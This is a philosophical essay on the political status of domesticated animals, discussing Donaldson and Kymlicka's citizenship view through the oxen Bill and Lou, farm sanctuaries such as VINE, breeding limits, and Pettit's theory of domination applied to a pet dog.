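Kymlicka and Donaldson ask whether the two oxen, Bill and Lou, liked pulling the plough, and whether they would have preferred mowing the meadow or taking cartloads of turnips to market. People could have investigated these questions, but the oxen could not have answered in words. They had dependent agency, which means they needed people to find out the answers and then act on them.

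Suppose a student wants to know whether Lou, before his injury, likes ploughing. He walks up to the yoke every morning, but that proves little, because he has done it for years and may expect trouble if he stops. She might proceed like this:

1. She makes it safe for him to refuse. He gets the same food and the same company whether he works or not.
2. She lets him spend several days ploughing and several days in the meadow, so that he knows what both are like.
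3. Each morning she opens one gate to the yoke and another to the meadow, and writes down which he takes.
4. She changes one thing at a time. If Lou goes to the yoke only when Bill is standing there, he may like Bill more than ploughing, and she can check by letting Bill graze instead.
5. She watches him while he works. If he keeps pulling towards the gate after an hour, he may like ploughing for an hour but not for a whole morning.
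6. She changes his working day to fit what she has found, and keeps checking.

Step 6 makes this more than a study of Lou, because his preferences then shape what happens to him, although he needed her help.

The method has limits. Lou's trainers probably started teaching him to accept the yoke when he was a calf, so his liking for it might be an adaptive preference. And he can only choose between things the student has thought of offering him.

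Bill's refusal is easier to interpret, because it went against years of training. Kymlicka and Donaldson think he meant that he would retire if Lou did, so that they could spend their days together in the back meadow. They mention photographs of the two sitting together in a field a couple of days before Lou's death. They may be right, but Bill could also have disliked the new ox, or been confused by a partner who moved differently. A handler could have had him pull a light cart alone to see whether he was refusing all work or only work with that ox. On any of these interpretations, though, it would have been wrong to make him plough with the new partner, so people can often respect an animal's choice without being sure of the reason.

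The college had its own interpretation, that the oxen would find the move unbearable. Kymlicka and Donaldson dismiss this as self-serving. An easy safeguard is to have someone with no stake in the answer do the interpreting. The college could also have tested its claim by taking the oxen for a short trailer ride.

Kymlicka and Donaldson think animals' minds seem mysterious mainly because people don't pay attention. They cite researchers in Budapest who recorded dogs barking in different situations and found that people could tell the barks apart. This is encouraging if you want to know whether a dog is playing or has heard a stranger, but it helps much less in finding out how a dog would like to live.

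### Whether dependence is an indignity

An ox depends on his handler for his whole life, however attentive she is, and abolitionists consider this a reason not to create such animals. Donaldson and Kymlicka (2013), in *A Defense of Animal Citizens and Sovereigns*, deny that dependence is demeaning or unnatural, since everyone depends on others at some time and to some degree. They think it is wrong to treat an individual as dependent where it could manage for itself, or to make it dependent in the first place, as people did through domestication.

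Francione and Charlton answer that dependent humans keep their basic rights, and that human dependence is mutual, is chosen, or reflects a society's decision to look after its more vulnerable members.

But a baby and a woman born with a severe cognitive disability have not chosen to depend on anyone. Other people have decided to look after them. A society could also decide to look after oxen and give them rights that somebody could enforce on their behalf, as Donaldson and Kymlicka propose. The answer describes well what Lou lacked, but it gives no reason why he could not have had it.

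Abolitionists can still say that people made cattle dependent on purpose. Donaldson and Kymlicka agree that this was wrong, which makes it hard to see why a farmer may still breed a calf, knowing that it will be as dependent as its parents. Donaldson and Kymlicka could reply that the wrong lay in narrowing what cattle were able to do, and that people don't repeat it if they raise the calf where it can learn to manage more for itself. That seems a reasonable reply for a hardy breed of cattle, but it is a poor one for bulldogs, which will need vets however they are raised.

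Some critics worry about danger rather than dignity. LSE's *Pets and Power* (2025) accepts that all lives are vulnerable, but says we can criticise social arrangements that make an individual more vulnerable. It cites Robert Goodin, who argues that the risks are especially serious when one side has much more power and is free to decide whether to supply what the other needs.

The college had this kind of power over Lou. Citizenship would have reduced that power, because a court could have ordered the college to let him retire. But Lou couldn't have brought the case himself, so a human would still have had to notice what was happening and go to court for him.

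### Why oxen and not deer

The citizenship view entitles an ox to more than a deer, even though a deer can suffer as much. Cochrane objects that what humans owe an animal depends on what the animal is like, not on which community it belongs to. In an exchange about *Zoopolis*, he therefore argued that all sentient animals have a right to health care. He even suggested that many domesticated animals have a weaker claim to public money than wild ones, since domesticated animals usually have owners who ought to pay.

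Donaldson and Kymlicka reply that children have parents who ought to look after them, and nobody thinks this weakens a child's claim to public health care. They also say that a health service can cover only those able to live by its rules. To give deer regular check-ups and vaccinations, vets would have to trap them and control where they went and what they ate.

This is a good reason not to enrol deer, but Cochrane could accept it and still say that deer and oxen have the same right, since he could add that treating deer usually does more harm than good. City pigeons are a good test of whether membership matters in itself, because they would be easy to treat but are not members. People bred their ancestors, but Donaldson and Kymlicka class them with squirrels and raccoons, as residents rather than citizens.

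Suppose a pigeon and a hen each break a wing in a storm, and a vet could treat either. On the citizenship view, the hen has a claim on the health service that the pigeon lacks, although people domesticated the ancestors of both. Donaldson and Kymlicka could say that pigeons have escaped the caste and now live their own lives. That explains why people should not force pigeons back into human society, but I doubt many people who saw the two birds would think it explains why only the hen should be treated.

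Oscar Horta, a philosopher who writes about the suffering of wild animals, raised the opposite problem in the same exchange. Most wild animals live hard lives, and many starve or get eaten. Horta asked why dependent agency is not good enough for them if it is good enough for an ox. Donaldson and Kymlicka answer that preventing hunger and predation would mean keeping each species in its own enclosure, which would turn nature into a zoo. They want to give domesticated animals more freedom than they have now, while this plan would give wild animals less. Many wild animals also resist captivity even after years of it, by trying to escape, attacking their keepers or refusing to perform.

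Taking this resistance seriously is consistent with taking Bill's seriously. But cattle put up with being managed partly because people bred them to, so an animal's failure to resist is much weaker evidence that managing it is acceptable.

### Unruly citizens, and citizens without politics

Plato joked that in a democratic city even the horses and donkeys wander the streets freely, bumping into anyone who does not get out of the way. Planinc (2014) takes this idea seriously in *Democracy, Despots and Wolves*. Drawing on Plato and Rousseau, she argues that democracies are prone to unlimited liberty that ends in tyranny, and that loosening our ideas of freedom and agency to fit animals increases the danger.

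In *Unruly Beasts*, Donaldson and Kymlicka (2014) reply that she is wrong about both animals and citizens. People are civil to each other mostly out of habit and fellow feeling. It never occurs to your neighbours to rob you, so they don't have to weigh up the arguments against it. Domesticated animals can be civil in the same way. Dogs in city parks, for example, learn to leave joggers and picnics alone.

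Donaldson and Kymlicka also cite research showing that people trust each other more in neighbourhoods where they walk dogs. This is weak evidence that animals improve democracy, since people may be more willing to get a dog where they already feel safe.

Their reply deals well with the donkeys but is less complete as an account of democracy, because a society's habits are sometimes unjust and its members have to argue about changing them. Kymlicka and Donaldson accept this, and give slavery as an example. They add that clever arguments can also mislead people, as they think happened when the college put a formula about carbon emissions ahead of its friendship with two oxen. But the college's critics also relied on arguments that the oxen could not have made.

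Hooley (2018), in *Political Agency, Citizenship, and Non-human Animals*, concludes that animals can be citizens without being political agents. He distinguishes citizenship as membership from citizenship as responsible political agency. A newborn baby is a citizen in the first sense, and the Romans had a form of citizenship that did not include the vote. Hooley thinks domesticated animals are members and that lawmakers should consider their preferences, but that none of them seems able to think about how society is organised.

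One newspaper report he cites is about a Labrador in Seattle who took the bus to the dog park by herself. She plainly knew where she wanted to go. If the other passengers got used to her and the bus company changed its rules, she would have helped bring that about, but it would be odd to say she had campaigned for it.

Donaldson and Kymlicka had already said in *Zoopolis* that animals could be citizens as members even if they were not political agents, so the disagreement is narrower than it first appears. They fear that an animal without political agency becomes a ward, whose guardians decide everything on its behalf. Hooley mentions a more enlightened form of wardship, in which guardians would have to find out what the animal wants and give that weight. For Lou, this might be much the same as citizenship on most days. But if he wanted something that his guardian thought was slightly bad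 for him, such as working on a stiff leg to be near Bill, the guardian could simply overrule him, while a fellow citizen would need a better reason.

### The newer book and the right to leave

Oxford University Press published Donaldson and Kymlicka's *Animals and the Right to Politics* in December 2025. A US bookseller dates the paperback to March 2026, so references may give either year.

The book makes a bolder claim about agency than *Zoopolis* did. Donaldson told Meijer, in *Doing Politics with Animals*, that many critics of the earlier book expected a political agent to be consciously trying to change a law or an institution. She and Kymlicka now say a political agent need only act in ways that affirm its own existence and help shape the life of a group, whether or not it thinks of this as politics. They also reject what Stacy Clifford Simplican calls the capacity contract, under which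 those who can justify rules to each other in abstract terms govern themselves and everyone else. They no longer describe wild animals as having sovereignty, because some readers took this as a defence of the modern state.

Donaldson and Kymlicka's best example is a troop of olive baboons in which tuberculosis killed the dominant males. *Political Animals*, their summary of the book, describes how the survivors, led by adult females, became more tolerant and cooperative instead of fighting over the vacant places. Young males who joined from other troops learned the new ways, which lasted after all the original survivors had died. This is good evidence that animals can keep up a way of life they have learned from each other. But the baboons were wild and ran their own affairs, so they do not show that cattle could run a college farm together with people.

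Such sharing would have to happen on a small scale, in a setting where humans and animals meet face to face and get to know each other. Donaldson and Kymlicka call this setting an agora, after the public square of a Greek city. Their examples include some farm sanctuaries, where people build things like ponds and shelters in response to what the animals do.

Donaldson and Kymlicka also say that domesticated animals have a right to leave. In 2014 they suggested letting animals try partial exits, and guessed that most horses would choose to spend less time with people and many dogs more. In the newer summary, domesticated animals live in a society shared with humans only until they can safely leave it, if they want to. Most cannot use this right yet, because there is less and less land without people and wild animals have a claim to what is left. Domesticated animals have also lost the skills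 and traditions their ancestors used to survive.

This improves the theory, because one of the original wrongs was closing off other ways of life, and membership alone does not reopen them. It also makes an animal's decision to stay more meaningful, just as the guesthouse cat's return each evening means more than Molly's calm. But a right that hardly any animal can use does little for the animals alive now, unless it obliges people to do something about the obstacles.

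Although a right to leave may never mean much for a bulldog, an ox's keepers might begin by leaving a gate open onto rough pasture, with other cattle there for him to learn from. He would have to be able to come back, since an ox that leaves in July does not know how he will feel in a Vermont January. He must also be free to stay, which is why Donaldson and Kymlicka can defend the right to leave and still object to turning cattle loose in the Netherlands.

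Three scholars responded to the summary in an online forum. Deckha, in *The Politics of Everyday Lives*, broadly agrees with it but wants family life to count as politics too. Feminists have long argued that raising children contributes to society, and she thinks the same is true of animals caring for their young. This would draw more attention to farming, which routinely breaks up animal families. She also wants people to examine how animals share power among themselves, since the females do most of the caring.

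In *Politics with Animals*, Cavalieri thinks the agora is a fine ideal, but that almost none of the conditions for it exist. She mentions a 26-storey building in China where a company plans to slaughter a million pigs a year, and asks how anyone could call that a relationship of trust. For now, she would rather support animals that resist, for instance by protecting those that escape. She might count Bill's refusal to pull as resistance, while Kymlicka and Donaldson see it as a member of the community saying what he would like. Either way, the people around him should have let him stop. Her objection does not show that citizenship is the wrong goal, and people could protect runaway cattle while working towards it.

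In *Can Human and Non-human Animals be Political Equals?*, Bauböck accepts that humans and animals can treat each other as equals on a sanctuary, but doubts that they can do so across a whole country. Democratic citizens are supposed to have equal power at every level of government, and holding office or debating a law takes knowledge that no animal can acquire. Giving a district more seats because it has more cattle would not help either. Edmundson points out that this would resemble the compromise that gave the American slave states extra representation for the people they enslaved. Yet national parliaments would make the laws that decide what happens in each agora. Bauböck concludes that animals can hardly be equal citizens of a democratic state, and that their lives will improve only if a majority of humans votes for it.

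Donaldson and Kymlicka acknowledge that the agora cannot replace politics on a larger scale. The case of Bill and Lou suggests that this is a significant concession. The students and handlers who worked with the two oxen were well placed to see what the animals wanted, and Bill had made his own wishes fairly plain. But the college's main reason for killing the oxen concerned greenhouse gases, and it could not have consulted them about that.

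## Farm sanctuaries as a test of shared life with animals

At a farm sanctuary, people look after formerly farmed animals without eating, selling or breeding them. The oxen Bill and Lou would have retired to one if Green Mountain College had accepted the offer for them. The organisation Farm Sanctuary, now based in Watkins Glen, New York, started the movement in North America in 1986. By 2015 the United States had at least fifty sanctuaries with a public profile, and National Geographic's *In Spain, sanctuaries give forever homes to rescued farmed animals* gives an estimate of 30 to 40 in Spain.

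Farm sanctuaries are the closest thing to a test of the citizenship view, because people there live with cattle, pigs and hens without using them. Donaldson and Kymlicka hope that what people and animals work out there can guide a wider society. The test is rough because farming has damaged the bodies and habits of most of the animals before they arrive.

### Four days at VINE

VINE Sanctuary covers a hundred acres of hills in central Vermont. In April 2018 it had more than 600 animals of about eighteen species. One herd of cows lived in an upper pasture, mostly apart from people. Cows, sheep, alpacas, turkeys and hens mixed freely in an area called the Commons. *Animal Agency in Community*, by Blattner, Donaldson and Wilcox, describes a visit by eight researchers from philosophy, law, politics and geography. They spent four days helping with the feeding and fencing, took notes, photographs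 and videos, and asked the people who lived and worked there for stories about the animals. They had questions in mind but no hypotheses to test. Afterwards they pooled their notes and sorted them into themes.

Many of the animals' decisions were about where to spend their time. Two chickens went into the infirmary sick, recovered and refused to leave, so it became their home. Some ducks took over a coop meant for roosters. The geese disliked the big pond and bathed in a water trough. A gate separates the Commons from the upper pasture, and some cows often stand beside it until someone lets them through, while others never do.

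They also chose their companions, sometimes from other species. A sheep called Shadow spent the days with the alpacas. Valkyrie, the only pig, avoided almost everyone but slept beside an alpaca called Domino. Two emus found the Commons stressful and now have their own territory.

The staff set most of the routines, but the animals changed some of them. An elderly cow called Autumn disliked the morning crush in the barn, so she waited outside until the others had gone and then ate the grain that staff had saved for her. The birds objected to being caught in the open for their daily health check, so the staff now check them as they leave the coop. One frail cow kept making it clear that she wanted to live with the upper herd. The staff usually keep frail cows on the gentler ground of the Commons, but they let her move.

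The staff do not always let the animals do what they want. A rooster called Baldy tries hard to stay out of the coop at night, but the staff shut him in because he does not watch out for predators. Pepper and Healey's account of when an animal's choice is final would probably support them, if Baldy does not understand the danger. The case of the frail cow is harder, because she may not have understood the risk of a fall on rough ground either. The staff seem to have judged that the company was worth the risk, a judgement a welfarist could also have made.

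The staff sometimes shape the animals' society on a larger scale. VINE takes in former fighting roosters, and at one point it had so many that pattrice jones, a co-founder who writes her name without capitals, thought the place felt like a prison yard run by bullies. The staff brought in ninety hens, and she says the atmosphere changed almost overnight. Her explanation is that the hens preferred the less violent roosters, so fighting no longer brought a rooster any status. She may be right, but the arrival of ninety hens would also have distracted the roosters.

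### What sympathetic visitors can find out

Donaldson helped invent the theory that the visit was meant to inform, and two of the three authors had given money to VINE, which they disclose. They also say they expected to find social norms among the animals, and they found them. The visit lasted only four days, and several of the best stories, including the one about the roosters, came from people who have devoted their lives to the sanctuary.

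These facts matter more for some findings than for others. Even a hostile observer would have recorded that two chickens would not leave an infirmary. Blattner and colleagues rely much more on interpretation when they say that a horned cow called Equinox had taken on the role of guardian. Their evidence is that he kept looking up from his food to watch the visitors while the rest of the herd ignored them, but he may have been more nervous than the others. Someone could check by keeping Equinox elsewhere for a morning and filming the herd when strangers arrive. If other cows then start to keep watch, they had probably been relying on him.

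The visitors chose VINE because it gives animals unusual freedom, so the study shows what is possible at a sanctuary, not what is normal. *Farmed Animal Sanctuaries*, an earlier paper by Donaldson and Kymlicka, describes the Pig Preserve in Tennessee, which keeps about a hundred pigs on a hundred acres and takes some that other sanctuaries had found aggressive and kept apart. The Preserve reports that much of this aggression soon disappears once the pigs have more space. These pigs have lived in both settings, so comparing their behavior gives better evidence than a visit to one place, although the Preserve is judging its own success and prefers younger, healthier pigs.

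The anthropologist Elan Abrell did much longer fieldwork, spending 24 months at American animal rescues, including a farm sanctuary in New York. In the resulting book, *Saving animals* (2021), Abrell found that carers repeatedly had to weigh an animal's freedom against its safety, the needs of the other animals and limited money. Abrell called the animals "sacrificial citizens" because they give up part of their freedom for the sanctuary as a whole. *Interrogating Captive Freedom* concludes that sanctuaries always involve some control, however much their staff want the animals to be free. Abrell is sympathetic to sanctuaries too, so the limits reported in both studies deserve more trust than the praise, because the observers would rather not have found them.

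Miriam Jones, VINE's other founder, writes that animals living with fences, enforced routines, forced sterilisation and force-feeding are not free, and she calls the small daily choices that sanctuaries allow "fake freedoms". Donaldson and Kymlicka think that goes too far. They distinguish micro-agency, which is choice within a way of life set by someone else, from macro-agency, which is choice between ways of life. Choosing where to sleep is micro-agency and worth having, but most sanctuaries offer little macro-agency.

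They compare the typical sanctuary with what the sociologist Erving Goffman called a total institution, such as an asylum or an orphanage, where one group of people runs every part of another group's life. Kind staff do not solve the problem and can make it harder to see, because people who think of themselves as carers tend not to notice when they are overriding someone. They model their alternative on Botton Village in Yorkshire, where about 150 people with intellectual disabilities live and work with 130 others who have chosen to live there and are not paid carers. The residents report being very satisfied with life there.

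This is encouraging, but people at Botton could tell a researcher if they were unhappy and object at meetings. At VINE, the humans try to make important decisions in the barn among the animals. This may stop them from thinking of cows as abstractions, but the cows' presence does not give them influence over a discussion about the budget. Donaldson and Kymlicka's other suggestion, that each sanctuary appoint someone to question every restriction on the animals, seems more likely to change decisions.

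Watching the animals inside the fence can't settle whether they would choose to live with people. Blattner and colleagues accept that life on a farm has probably given many of them adaptive preferences, and jones thinks the upper herd would happily explore beyond the boundary. Only a few animals, such as the Muscovy ducks, can leave and return as they please. The ducks' return is some evidence that they want to be there, or at least that they like the food, but it doesn't show what the cows would choose if they could leave.

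### Who may have young

A small private sanctuary near Kingston, Ontario, had three turkeys, a male and two females, of a hardy breed that could fly over the fence. The people there took the eggs away to prevent breeding. Perhaps for that reason, one of the females built a nest outside, and she later came back with a chick. They stayed for a while. Then both females and the chick left to join a flock of wild turkeys and have not returned. The male stayed behind and became devoted to two mallard ducks. The females had tried both ways of life before they left, so their departure is better evidence of what they wanted than anything they did inside the fence. The episode also suggests that preventing animals from breeding can matter a good deal to them.

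Almost all sanctuaries prevent breeding by sterilising animals or keeping the sexes apart. The Global Federation of Animal Sanctuaries' *Standards for Ruminant Sanctuaries* (2023) rule out intentional breeding and require contraception. If a ewe arrives pregnant, the sanctuary must care for her, and may take her lamb away to rear by hand only if the life of the ewe or lamb is in danger. VINE is less strict. Most of its male animals arrive at least partly neutered, and it sterilises others only as a last resort. It lets some birds hatch and raise chicks if they are determined to and seem able to do so safely.

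Abolitionists want no further generations of domesticated animals, so they can welcome the usual sanctuary policy of sterilising every animal. Most sanctuaries do not publicly share the abolitionists' aim. They say they sterilise animals because they are short of space, and many add that they do not want to perpetuate farming. On the citizenship view, routine sterilisation wrongs the animals because it interferes with their bodies and family lives without considering what each one needs.

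Donaldson and Kymlicka list several interests that sterilisation could affect: sex, caring for the young, having young animals around and belonging to a community that carries on. A ewe presumably has no wish for descendants as such, and she can have some of these things without giving birth. For example, Autumn, the elderly cow at VINE, had lost nine calves on a dairy farm, and after the researchers' visit she adopted a calf called Gemini.

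Sterilisation can even benefit an animal. Julie Ann Smith, who has written about living with rabbits, argues that unneutered rabbits spend so much time mating, marking and competing that they have little left for anything else, and that neutered ones get on better and show more of their abilities. If she is right, a rabbit may gain more from neutering than it loses, but it has not agreed to the procedure, and the argument may not apply to sheep.

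How a sanctuary prevents births matters too. Castration is permanent and reduces the desire for sex, while separation is reversible but deprives an animal of its companions. Taking a bird's eggs lets her mate but not raise chicks. A sanctuary that has to prevent births owes each animal the method that deprives it of the least, which will not always be the cheapest.

### Reasons for limiting births

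The best reason for preventing a pregnancy is the mother's own health. Many dairy cows arrive worn out or injured by repeated pregnancies. Breeders have given some turkeys such thin skin that the male tears the female's back when he mounts her. Many hens lay almost every day, which makes them prone to cancer, so some sanctuaries give them a hormonal implant to suppress laying. These are good reasons to intervene for these animals, but they do not justify sterilising a healthy ewe from a hardy flock.

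The health of the young can be a reason not to continue a whole breed. Breeders have made many farmed animals grow so fast that their hearts and lungs cannot support them if they live to maturity. As with bulldogs, it is hard to say who would be wronged by breeding another generation, but doing so still seems bad. This justifies letting the worst-affected breeds die out or crossing them with hardier ones, and there would still be chickens in either case.

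The usual reason for sterilising sanctuary animals is lack of room. Donaldson and Kymlicka reply that nobody would sterilise people in a refugee camp to make space for more refugees. The comparison shows that a shortage does not by itself entitle anyone to operate on a healthy body. But people in a camp can decide to put off having children, and many do, whereas a ram won't stop mating because food is short. The federation's standards also forbid sanctuaries to kill animals to make space, so a full sanctuary can limit its numbers only by limiting births and turning rescued animals away. Donaldson and Kymlicka accept that births need some limit, but they object to preventing all of them.

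Suppose a sanctuary has room for a hundred sheep, half of them ewes, and each sheep arrives young and lives for twelve years. About eight places become free each year. If the staff keep four of them for lambs born there, the flock will settle at about 48 sanctuary-born sheep and 52 rescued ones, and each ewe can have about one lamb in her life. A sanctuary with limited room can therefore allow some births and doesn't have to let its flock die out.

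Still, each lamb born at a sanctuary takes a place that a sheep from a farm could have had. The farmed sheep already exists and will probably be slaughtered, while a lamb that is never conceived loses nothing. A ewe kept from breeding may lose something, but hardly as much as the sheep that dies. As long as farms produce far more animals than sanctuaries can take, a sanctuary has a good defence for giving every place to a rescued animal.

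That defence holds only while farms exist. Today a ban on breeding in sanctuaries does not threaten sheep with extinction, because farmers still breed them. If farming ended, the same ban would leave no sheep in human care within a sheep's lifetime. But there would also be no slaughter to save sheep from, so the main reason for the ban would be gone. The shortage of space justifies pausing breeding while the emergency lasts, but not letting the population die out, which is what abolitionists want.

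A shortage of good homes might last longer. Sheep need people who will check their feet, shear them and sit up with them when they are ill, and there may be fewer such people once nobody can make money from sheep. This too limits how many sheep there should be. If people came forward to care for only a thousand, there should be only a thousand, and if nobody did, it would be wrong to breed any. The population would then die out because it lacked carers, not because it is wrong for sheep to live with people.

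Abolitionists can instead argue from risk. A sheep cannot report a cruel keeper, and even a good keeper may misread it. Wrongly preventing all births would harm only the sheep alive now, while wrongly allowing them would let sheep go on suffering in every generation. This argument is serious and does not assume that dependence is undignified, but it gives no weight to the good lives that breeding would create. Applied consistently, it would also count against having human children, some of whom will suffer badly. Abolitionists can answer that a sheep runs a greater risk because most children grow up able to complain. Outside inspections would reduce that risk, as would attentive staff, like those at VINE who noticed that the birds hate being caught in the open.

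A sanctuary that allows a few births has to choose which animals will breed. Staff who picked their calmest, friendliest ewes would be continuing domestication, and after some generations the flock's contentment would be weaker evidence of how well it was living. A lottery would avoid this. Staff could also choose ewes that give birth without help and find their own food, so that later generations needed people less. Francione could object that humans would still be controlling the animals' breeding. That is true, but sterilising every ewe also controls it, and ewes that needed less help would have a better chance of using a right to leave.

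## The kind owner who holds unchecked power

Carers at good sanctuaries and most pet owners mean well, but they have far more power over their animals than they use. Joan, an imaginary retired teacher, has a spaniel called Alfie. In nine years she has never hit him or left him alone overnight. He sleeps where he likes and picks the route on most walks. She has never considered chaining him in the yard, selling him or having him put down, but she could do any of these tomorrow, and in many places nobody could stop her.

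A welfarist would find little wrong with Alfie's life. On Philip Pettit's theory of freedom, something is still wrong, because Alfie's good life depends on what Joan happens to want. Pettit devised the theory for people, so it isn't obvious whether it applies to a dog.

### Pettit's three conditions

Gädeke (2020), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, quotes the definition that Pettit gave in 1997. It sets three conditions for one party to dominate another:

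1. The first party is able to interfere with the second.
2. It can do so arbitrarily.
3. The interference would affect particular choices that are open to the second party.

Interference includes more than force. Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, counts removing an option, replacing it with a different one (usually by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, and credibly threatening to do any of these. Joan removes an option when she shuts the garden gate. She would replace one if she fitted Alfie with a collar that shocked him at the boundary, and she misrepresents one when she pretends to throw his ball.

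"Arbitrary" here means unchecked, not unfair or capricious. According to Simpson's *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* (2017), Pettit now prefers "uncontrolled", meaning that the person who faces the interference has no control over it. Simpson gives the example of a man who wants to drink less, so he gives a friend the key to his drinks cabinet and makes her promise not to return it until 24 hours after he asks for it. When she makes him wait, she interferes with his choice but does not dominate him, because she is following his instructions. Joan keeps the dog treats in a high cupboard for Alfie's own good, but he never asked her to.

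The third condition limits what Alfie could complain about. Pettit (2024) holds in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* that someone who is unable to take an option is not a candidate for freedom in that choice. Alfie is unable to vote, so denying him a vote doesn't make him unfree. But he can choose between the sofa and his basket, or between following a scent and coming when Joan calls, and she can interfere in both choices.

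Joan can dominate her dog even if it is stronger than she is. Gädeke argues that domination depends on laws and customs that back one side. A slave might be stronger and cleverer than his master, but the law would still back his master. In the same way, a frail woman can dominate a mastiff, because if the dog ran off, a neighbour would read the tag on its collar and bring it back to her.

### Why kindness does not make a dog free

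Pettit often compares kind masters to a rider who lets the reins go slack. The horse goes where it likes, but the rider can pull on the reins at any moment. In *Enjoying freedom of will and freedom of status*, Pettit applies this to Nora, the heroine of Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. The law of the time lets her husband, Thorvald, decide whether she leaves the house, whom she sees and which church she attends. In Pettit's telling, Thorvald dotes on her and lets her do as she pleases. He may even wish he did not have this power. John Stuart Mill felt this way about the rights English law gave him over his wife, as Mounk recalls in *Philip Pettit on What It Means to Be Free*. But Nora does as she wishes only because Thorvald is willing, so Pettit concludes that his will is in charge.

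Pettit argues that Thorvald's love does not make Nora free, even while it lasts. If freedom meant being able to do what you want, a prisoner could free himself by learning to like his cell, which is absurd. Pettit thinks it is just as wrong to suppose that people can free themselves by winning the goodwill of the powerful. In both cases someone's wishes have changed, but the power to stop the person has not. Both points apply to pets. Breeders have produced dogs that like the life people give them, and dogs are very good at making people fond of them. If Pettit is right, neither of these makes a dog free.

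Joan's principles are not enough either. She may be convinced that hurting Alfie would be wrong, but people sometimes act against their convictions out of weakness or malice, so Pettit thinks only an external check is enough. The philosopher Robert Sparrow applies the same reasoning to a benevolent superintelligence.

Simpson objects that, by this standard, nobody is free. He imagines a slave with three benevolent masters. None of them could overpower the slave alone, but any two could together. The slave still depends on their joint goodwill, but the same kind of dependence affects everyone who lives among people who could gang up on them, including kings and generals. If Simpson is right, Alfie is no less free by this standard than anyone else.

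As an answer, Pettit's 2026 paper suggests that people need adequate security, not absolute security, and that the prospect of disgrace may be enough to hold the powerful back. A village that would shun Joan for beating Alfie therefore gives him some protection. But the villagers cannot see into her kitchen, and Alfie cannot tell anyone what happens there, whereas most adults who fear their neighbours can at least report them.

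### Whether unused power can matter to a dog

Alfie doesn't know that Joan owns him, but she can still dominate him, because Pettit's account requires her to know about her power and doesn't require him to. Pettit points out that someone may learn only afterwards that they were in another person's power, and will then see that they were badly placed at the time. Alfie will never learn this, so we still need an explanation of what is bad for him about being in Joan's power.

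Pettit's explanations mostly concern people. In passages that Gädeke quotes, he says that domination creates uncertainty and takes away a person's standing as someone worth listening to. His test of adequate security is whether people can look each other in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Alfie looks Joan in the eye all day. He does not worry about what she might do, and no law could give him the standing of an equal in conversation. Eze Paez argues that freedom from domination can still benefit beings without free will, according to GREEA's *New publication*, a notice from a Canadian research group. The benefit to Alfie would have to be something other than self-respect.

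Niko Kolodny, the philosopher Pettit answers in the 2026 paper, thinks the real evil is that one person ranks below another. This happens only if the difference in power registers with them, for instance because the stronger one uses it or the weaker one submits. Kolodny has only humans in mind. On his account, a master could presumably put things right by refusing to use or endorse his power. Joan could not do that even for a day, because Alfie needs a lead near the road.

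The usual reply to Pettit is that only the use of power, or the chance of its use, matters. Gädeke cites Jeremy Waldron, who thinks that talk about someone's capacity to interfere is just a way of estimating how likely they are to interfere. This sounds right for dogs, especially to anyone who agrees with Cochrane that freedom is good for dogs only because of what it brings them. Rossi (2020), in *Pet Ownership and the Ethical Perils of Domination*, takes a similar view. His dog wants to chase squirrels, but he doubts that it also wants to be able to chase them without constraint.

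Even on Waldron's view, Joan's kindness is a weak guarantee that Alfie will be treated well. Suppose that each year there is a 1% chance that Joan stops looking after him well, because she falls ill, runs out of money or marries a man who hates dogs. Over a twelve-year life, the chance that this happens at some point is about 11%. If she dies first, her heirs inherit him as property. So someone who cares only about what happens to Alfie still has a reason to want limits on an owner's power, however gentle the present owner is.

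Pettit and Waldron clearly disagree only when the risk is zero. If Joan were certain to outlive Alfie and stay kind, Waldron would have nothing left to object to, while Pettit would have to say that Alfie is as unfree as before. If the same were true of Thorvald, most people would side with Pettit, because Nora can understand that she lives by permission and has good reason to resent it. It is much harder to say what Alfie would still be missing. Healey and Pepper would point out that Joan makes decisions he could make for himself, but that objection covers only the control she uses. They also object to her having even unused power if she has it because she wanted company, but that objection would not apply if she had taken Alfie in for his sake. Pettit's definition therefore fits a dog well enough, but unused power seems to be bad for the dog mostly because someone might use it.

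### Letting someone else object for the animal

If Joan does dominate Alfie, it is unclear what could put this right while he still lives with her. Pettit holds that officials with power over people must track those people's interests, and that the people must be able to challenge the officials' decisions. A dog cannot challenge its owner's decisions. The political theorist Marcel Wissenburg therefore thinks that human rule over animals will always be domination, however benevolent. He compares it to feudalism, in which everyone has a place and some rights, and those at the top look after the harmony of the whole.

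Allen and von Essen disagree. They first consider dropping the second requirement, as Frank Lovett and Christian List do. Officials would then only have to serve animals' interests while a neutral third party enforced the rules. But Gwilym Blunt, a critic of Lovett and List, pointed out that an idealised apartheid could meet this standard. White officials could sincerely consider what is good for black people, and an incorruptible umpire could enforce the rules those officials wrote. Black people would still be dominated, because they could not challenge the rules.

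Allen and von Essen therefore keep the second requirement but let a proxy, such as an animal rights organisation, meet it by contesting the rules on the animals' behalf instead of merely enforcing them. One objection is that apartheid could have had white proxies for black people. Allen and von Essen answer that black people were able to speak and to choose representatives, and that the system wronged them by refusing to recognise this. Some people with severe cognitive disabilities cannot do these things, and we accept that others may speak for them, provided that the proxies' claims can be defended and disputed in public.

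This is a good answer to Wissenburg, since few people would describe the care of a severely disabled woman as feudalism. But it may not give Alfie freedom in Pettit's sense, because he cannot choose his proxy or dismiss a bad one. Animal advocates disagree about whether cats should go outdoors, and cats cannot choose which advocate speaks for them. A dog with a proxy depends on the goodwill of two people instead of one. He is safer, because either might protect him from the other, but he still does not control what they do.

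An animal might have a little control without understanding it, though. At VINE, the staff changed the daily health check because the birds objected to being caught in the open. If a law required inspectors to remove any dog that repeatedly cowered from its owner, the dog's behaviour would limit what the owner could do, whatever she or the inspector wanted. This would depend on the inspector being honest, just as a human's complaint depends on an honest judge.

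The proxies that Allen and von Essen describe also work in public, where they argue about laws and policies. They could oppose a rule that let shops keep rabbits in tiny cages, but they would not be there when Joan decided whether to leave Alfie alone for the weekend.

### Affection, dominance and the law

The geographer Yi-Fu Tuan argued in *Dominance and Affection* (1984) that people's affection for their pets is inseparable from their dominance over them. Kirkus Reviews quotes his description of a pet as "a diminished being" that serves its owner's vanity and pleasure. He applied the word "pet" to potted plants, zoo animals, slaves, court fools and children. The reviewer found his view of power too reductive. His category is also too broad to help much here, because it includes potted plants, which make no choices and so cannot be dominated on Pettit's conditions.

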